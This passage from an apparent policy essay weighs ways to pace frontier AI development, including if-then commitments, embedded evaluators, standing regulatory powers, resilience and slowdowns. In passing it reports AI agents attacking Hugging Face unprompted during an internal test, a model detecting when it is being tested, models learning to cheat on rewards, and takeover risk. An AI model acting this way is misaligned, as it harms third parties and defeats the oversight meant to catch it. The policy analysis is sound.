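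Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* bases its proposal on that difference. They want governments to prepare to regulate without yet deciding what to restrict, by hiring experts, collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and writing definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Collingridge likewise favoured decisions that are easy to reverse. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That seems right for whistleblower protection but optimistic for compulsory testing before release, which they also propose.

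### How the remedies cope with forecast error

| Remedy | If progress is faster than forecast | If progress is slower than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | The trigger comes sooner, but the safeguard may not be ready | Almost no cost until the trigger |
| Earlier triggers | There is some margin, though it shrinks as progress speeds up | Developers restrict models that are still harmless |
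| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders notice sooner | A modest cost, and better evidence that progress is slow |
| Standing powers for regulators | Officials can act within weeks | A low cost, unless officials misuse the powers |
| Resilience measures | Some protection is already in place | Most of the work still helps against other threats |
| Deliberate slowdown | Every other safeguard gets more time | The benefits of AI arrive later for little gain in safety |

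#### If-then commitments and earlier triggers

An if-then commitment depends on a test result, so nobody has to predict a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes an industry-wide version. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause certain work whenever a model fails, and notify other developers, who would also pause.

If the safeguard takes 12 months and work on it starts only when a model fails the test, the developer has to wait 12 months. Forecast error then makes the pause longer, and the pause keeps people safe only if the developer waits. Anthropic's promise to wait lasted until February 2026.

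Rodriguez (2026) likes the flexibility of such checkpoints, because a company that can prove its model safe loses almost no time. But she objects that the dangerous model already exists by then, so thieves could steal it or it might try to escape. Checkpoints also depend on safety tests, and she reports that around half the time, GPT-6 Astra could detect that it was being tested.

Setting the trigger lower gives more lead time. OpenAI did something similar when it applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that the model needed them. But a margin measured in capability gives less notice as progress speeds up. Three doublings take 12 months at the recent doubling time of four months, but only six months if the doubling time falls to two. A trigger that goes off too often on harmless models may also lose support before a dangerous model appears.

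#### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators inside a company can see models that outsiders cannot. Fist and Khan note that companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If time horizons double every four months, a two-month gap means the public is judging progress by models whose horizons are about 30% shorter than those of the best internal models.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic has offered six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones reports that this falls far short of the independence bank examiners have. Companies decide how much access to give. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not delivered full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

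Better information is also useless if nobody acts on it. Evaluators can help people notice a problem sooner, but a company or a regulator still has to stop the work.

#### Standing powers

A regulator that already has legal authority can skip the slowest part of the process. If an order takes one month, officials in the 40-hour example can wait until the horizon is about 34 hours, when they will know much more about the danger than they would at 5 hours.

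Amodei proposed powers like this in June 2026. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), his proposal would have independent assessors test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The government could then block or reverse a release if the model posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that might accelerate the other three.

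The US government already has some leverage. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. This shows a government can act in weeks. But officials used export rules, which are poorly suited to a model that causes harm inside the company that built it.

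Broad powers also increase the damage that a careless or vindictive government can do. A regulator could hold back one company's model to help another, or be too cautious, and the public would never know which medical discoveries it had delayed.

#### Resilience

Resilience measures reduce the harm when other safeguards fail. They include repairing software, training people to respond to incidents and stockpiling protective equipment. Their value depends least on forecasts because they also help against ordinary hackers and natural pandemics. They work even if the dangerous model comes from a developer that ignored the rules.

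Fist and Khan think resilience measures suit some threats better than others. In cybersecurity, defenders can get early access to a new model and use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Threats to human health are harder to defend against, because bodies cannot be patched like software and protective equipment takes time to make and distribute. Bengio and colleagues found large gaps in the evidence on whether resilience measures work, although funding for them has grown.

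#### A deliberate slowdown

Unlike the other remedies, a slowdown lengthens the doubling time. If work on the 12-month safeguard started when the horizon was 12 hours, and a slowdown stretched the doubling time from four months to eight, the horizon would take almost 14 months to reach 40 hours. The safeguard would be ready nearly two months early instead of five months late.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares several ways to slow frontier AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies may use their computing power only to serve customers. A less drastic rule would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so if they disguised other research as safety work, they would be giving it to competitors.

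These fixed shares gain most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help more with safety research.

Another option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. If horizons double every four months, the best available models would have horizons almost five times as long as those of the models researchers could use. If they double every seven months, the ratio would be only about 2.4. The rule would therefore restrict research more if progress is fast than if the sceptics are right, which makes it unusually robust to forecast error, though auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research.

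In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk itself, as judged by outside assessors. Its example is a limit of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If the risks were independent, that would add up to about 11% over a year for one company and 30% for three, which is alarmingly high. Nobody can yet measure such risks well enough to tell 1% from 2%, and companies would press the assessors for lower estimates.

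### Arguments for slowing down soon

Amodei bases his case on two changes in 2026. AI began to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from today's models.

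In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. It proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of development.

Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers see the first essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how he would find out if it could not. Commercial motives are a good reason to judge Anthropic by what it gives up, though they do not make the argument wrong. The 6-to-12-month figure depends on the acceleration continuing, which OpenAI's data do not clearly support.

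Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text of an open letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

This position depends least on a forecast. Governments will have spent some money on tools they do not use if progress is slow, but they will not have to invent those tools in an emergency if it is fast. The signatures are weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think. By one count, signatories made up about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ranging from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at DeepMind, though they included many of the most senior people.

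Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter is too mild. He argues that "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence, so mentioning them makes the problem sound more manageable than it is. Mowshowitz replies that the wording was deliberately vague so that people who disagree about the danger could still sign. That makes the letter a better first step, but its supporters may split once someone proposes an actual limit.

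Paul Christiano goes much further. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks only for himself. In lectures in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put the chance at roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He argues that training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to cheat, and that penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If so, passing more tests would be weak reassurance. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, while they build the security and governance they will need to slow down more later.

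Christiano also says that no quantitative model or comparable past event can supply a probability, so his 50% estimate is a personal judgement. Mother Jones describes his warning of a possible disaster within six months as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. But his case for slowing down does not depend on that estimate, because even a 5% chance would justify large sacrifices if a slowdown would reduce it substantially. The more important disagreement is whether a slowdown would reduce the risk that much.

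Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Their forecasts moved by years within three months, so a policy that makes sense only if AI reaches that level in 2027 would be fragile. Mowshowitz's test is better, since it requires that a plan work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and not collapse if it arrives later.

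### Arguments for carrying on

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against emergency measures. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this will give people time to notice problems and adapt. They favour resilience over restricting who can build powerful AI, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

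The field evidence on coding supports part of this, since large increases in code have led to much smaller increases in released software. But some harms can happen before adoption. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, before any customer had the model. An attacker needs only one organisation to be vulnerable, so slow adoption by everyone else offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for effects on jobs than for cyberattacks or loss of control.

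Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, 2026). He argues in Business Today's *'If you're not confident... don't release it'* that no new laws are necessary because market forces already discourage companies from selling unsafe products. In his view, a company that feels it is losing control should pause, fix the problem and continue.

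This works well when the customers who suffer the harm can take their business elsewhere, but less well when the victim is a third party, as Hugging Face was, or when the company is only using the model internally. Huang also relies on companies to notice that they are losing control, and OpenAI did not notice for eight days. Nvidia sells chips, and a slowdown would reduce demand for them. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts Huang's advice to pause with his later claim that there is no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. The two statements are compatible, but no evidence could justify a probability of exactly zero.

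President Trump's main argument is that slowing down would give China the advantage (reported in Turkish by TRT Haber in *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*). If Chinese companies caught up and took fewer precautions, an American slowdown could leave the world with more dangerous AI and weaker American influence.

The administration has been less hands-off than this suggests. According to an article from the office of Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu, a June executive order told federal agencies to develop strategies for securing advanced models and for using AI in cyber defence. Lieu also wants mandatory standards. The order is aimed more at resilience than at slowing development, so the administration and its critics disagree more about limiting development than about preparing for risks.

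#### The cost of acting too early

Opponents of early rules have a good point that some mistakes are hard to undo, such as writing into law a compute threshold that soon goes out of date. Winter and Bullock add that strict rules may drive developers to countries with less oversight, and that a precautionary approach gives little guidance on what to regulate.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If a slowdown postponed cures by a year, the people who died for lack of them would be as real as the victims of a cyberattack, though much harder to identify.

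Fist and Khan think pacing need not have this effect, because companies could move computing power and talent from automating AI research to applying existing models in medicine and other fields. But companies might not move their best researchers to medicine just because a rule stopped them from doing something else, so the benefits depend on incentives that nobody has tested. Fist and Khan also warn that politicians who wait for a crisis may choose much cruder measures, and give a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

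### When competitors do not slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, although none can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

If that describes AI companies accurately, promises are not enough and governments must punish anyone who breaks them. But a company might prefer to slow down as long as it can be sure that the others are doing so. Such a company mainly needs reliable information about the others, which embedded evaluators could provide. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's first essay, as one would expect if their companies had this preference, though this is weak evidence because expressing support did not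 require them to do anything.

Company policies already take competitors into account. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's no longer requires it to hold back while less careful developers go ahead. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that companies set themselves speed limits, with an exception if complying would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Such an exception is reasonable for one company, but if every company has one, a single reckless developer can release all the others from their commitments.

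Rodriguez points out that waiting makes the problem harder. Today a company that pauses for a month loses about a month to its rivals. If a rival's automated researchers were making progress four times as fast, the company would fall behind by four months of progress at today's pace. A slowdown that companies could agree to now might set them back too far for any of them to accept a year later.

Countries face the same difficulty. Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips to China and protect models from theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. The AI Futures Project argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal their algorithms. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down alone. But Chinese companies also make some progress independently,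 and nobody knows how much of their progress depends on American work.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Because the two governments do not trust each other, each would need ways to verify that the other was complying.

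They are a long way from that. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's first proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline does not let either check what the other is training. Inspection methods and the trust to use them also take time to develop, probably more than 12 months. By the lead-time rule, work on verification should begin well before either government decides it wants a slowdown.
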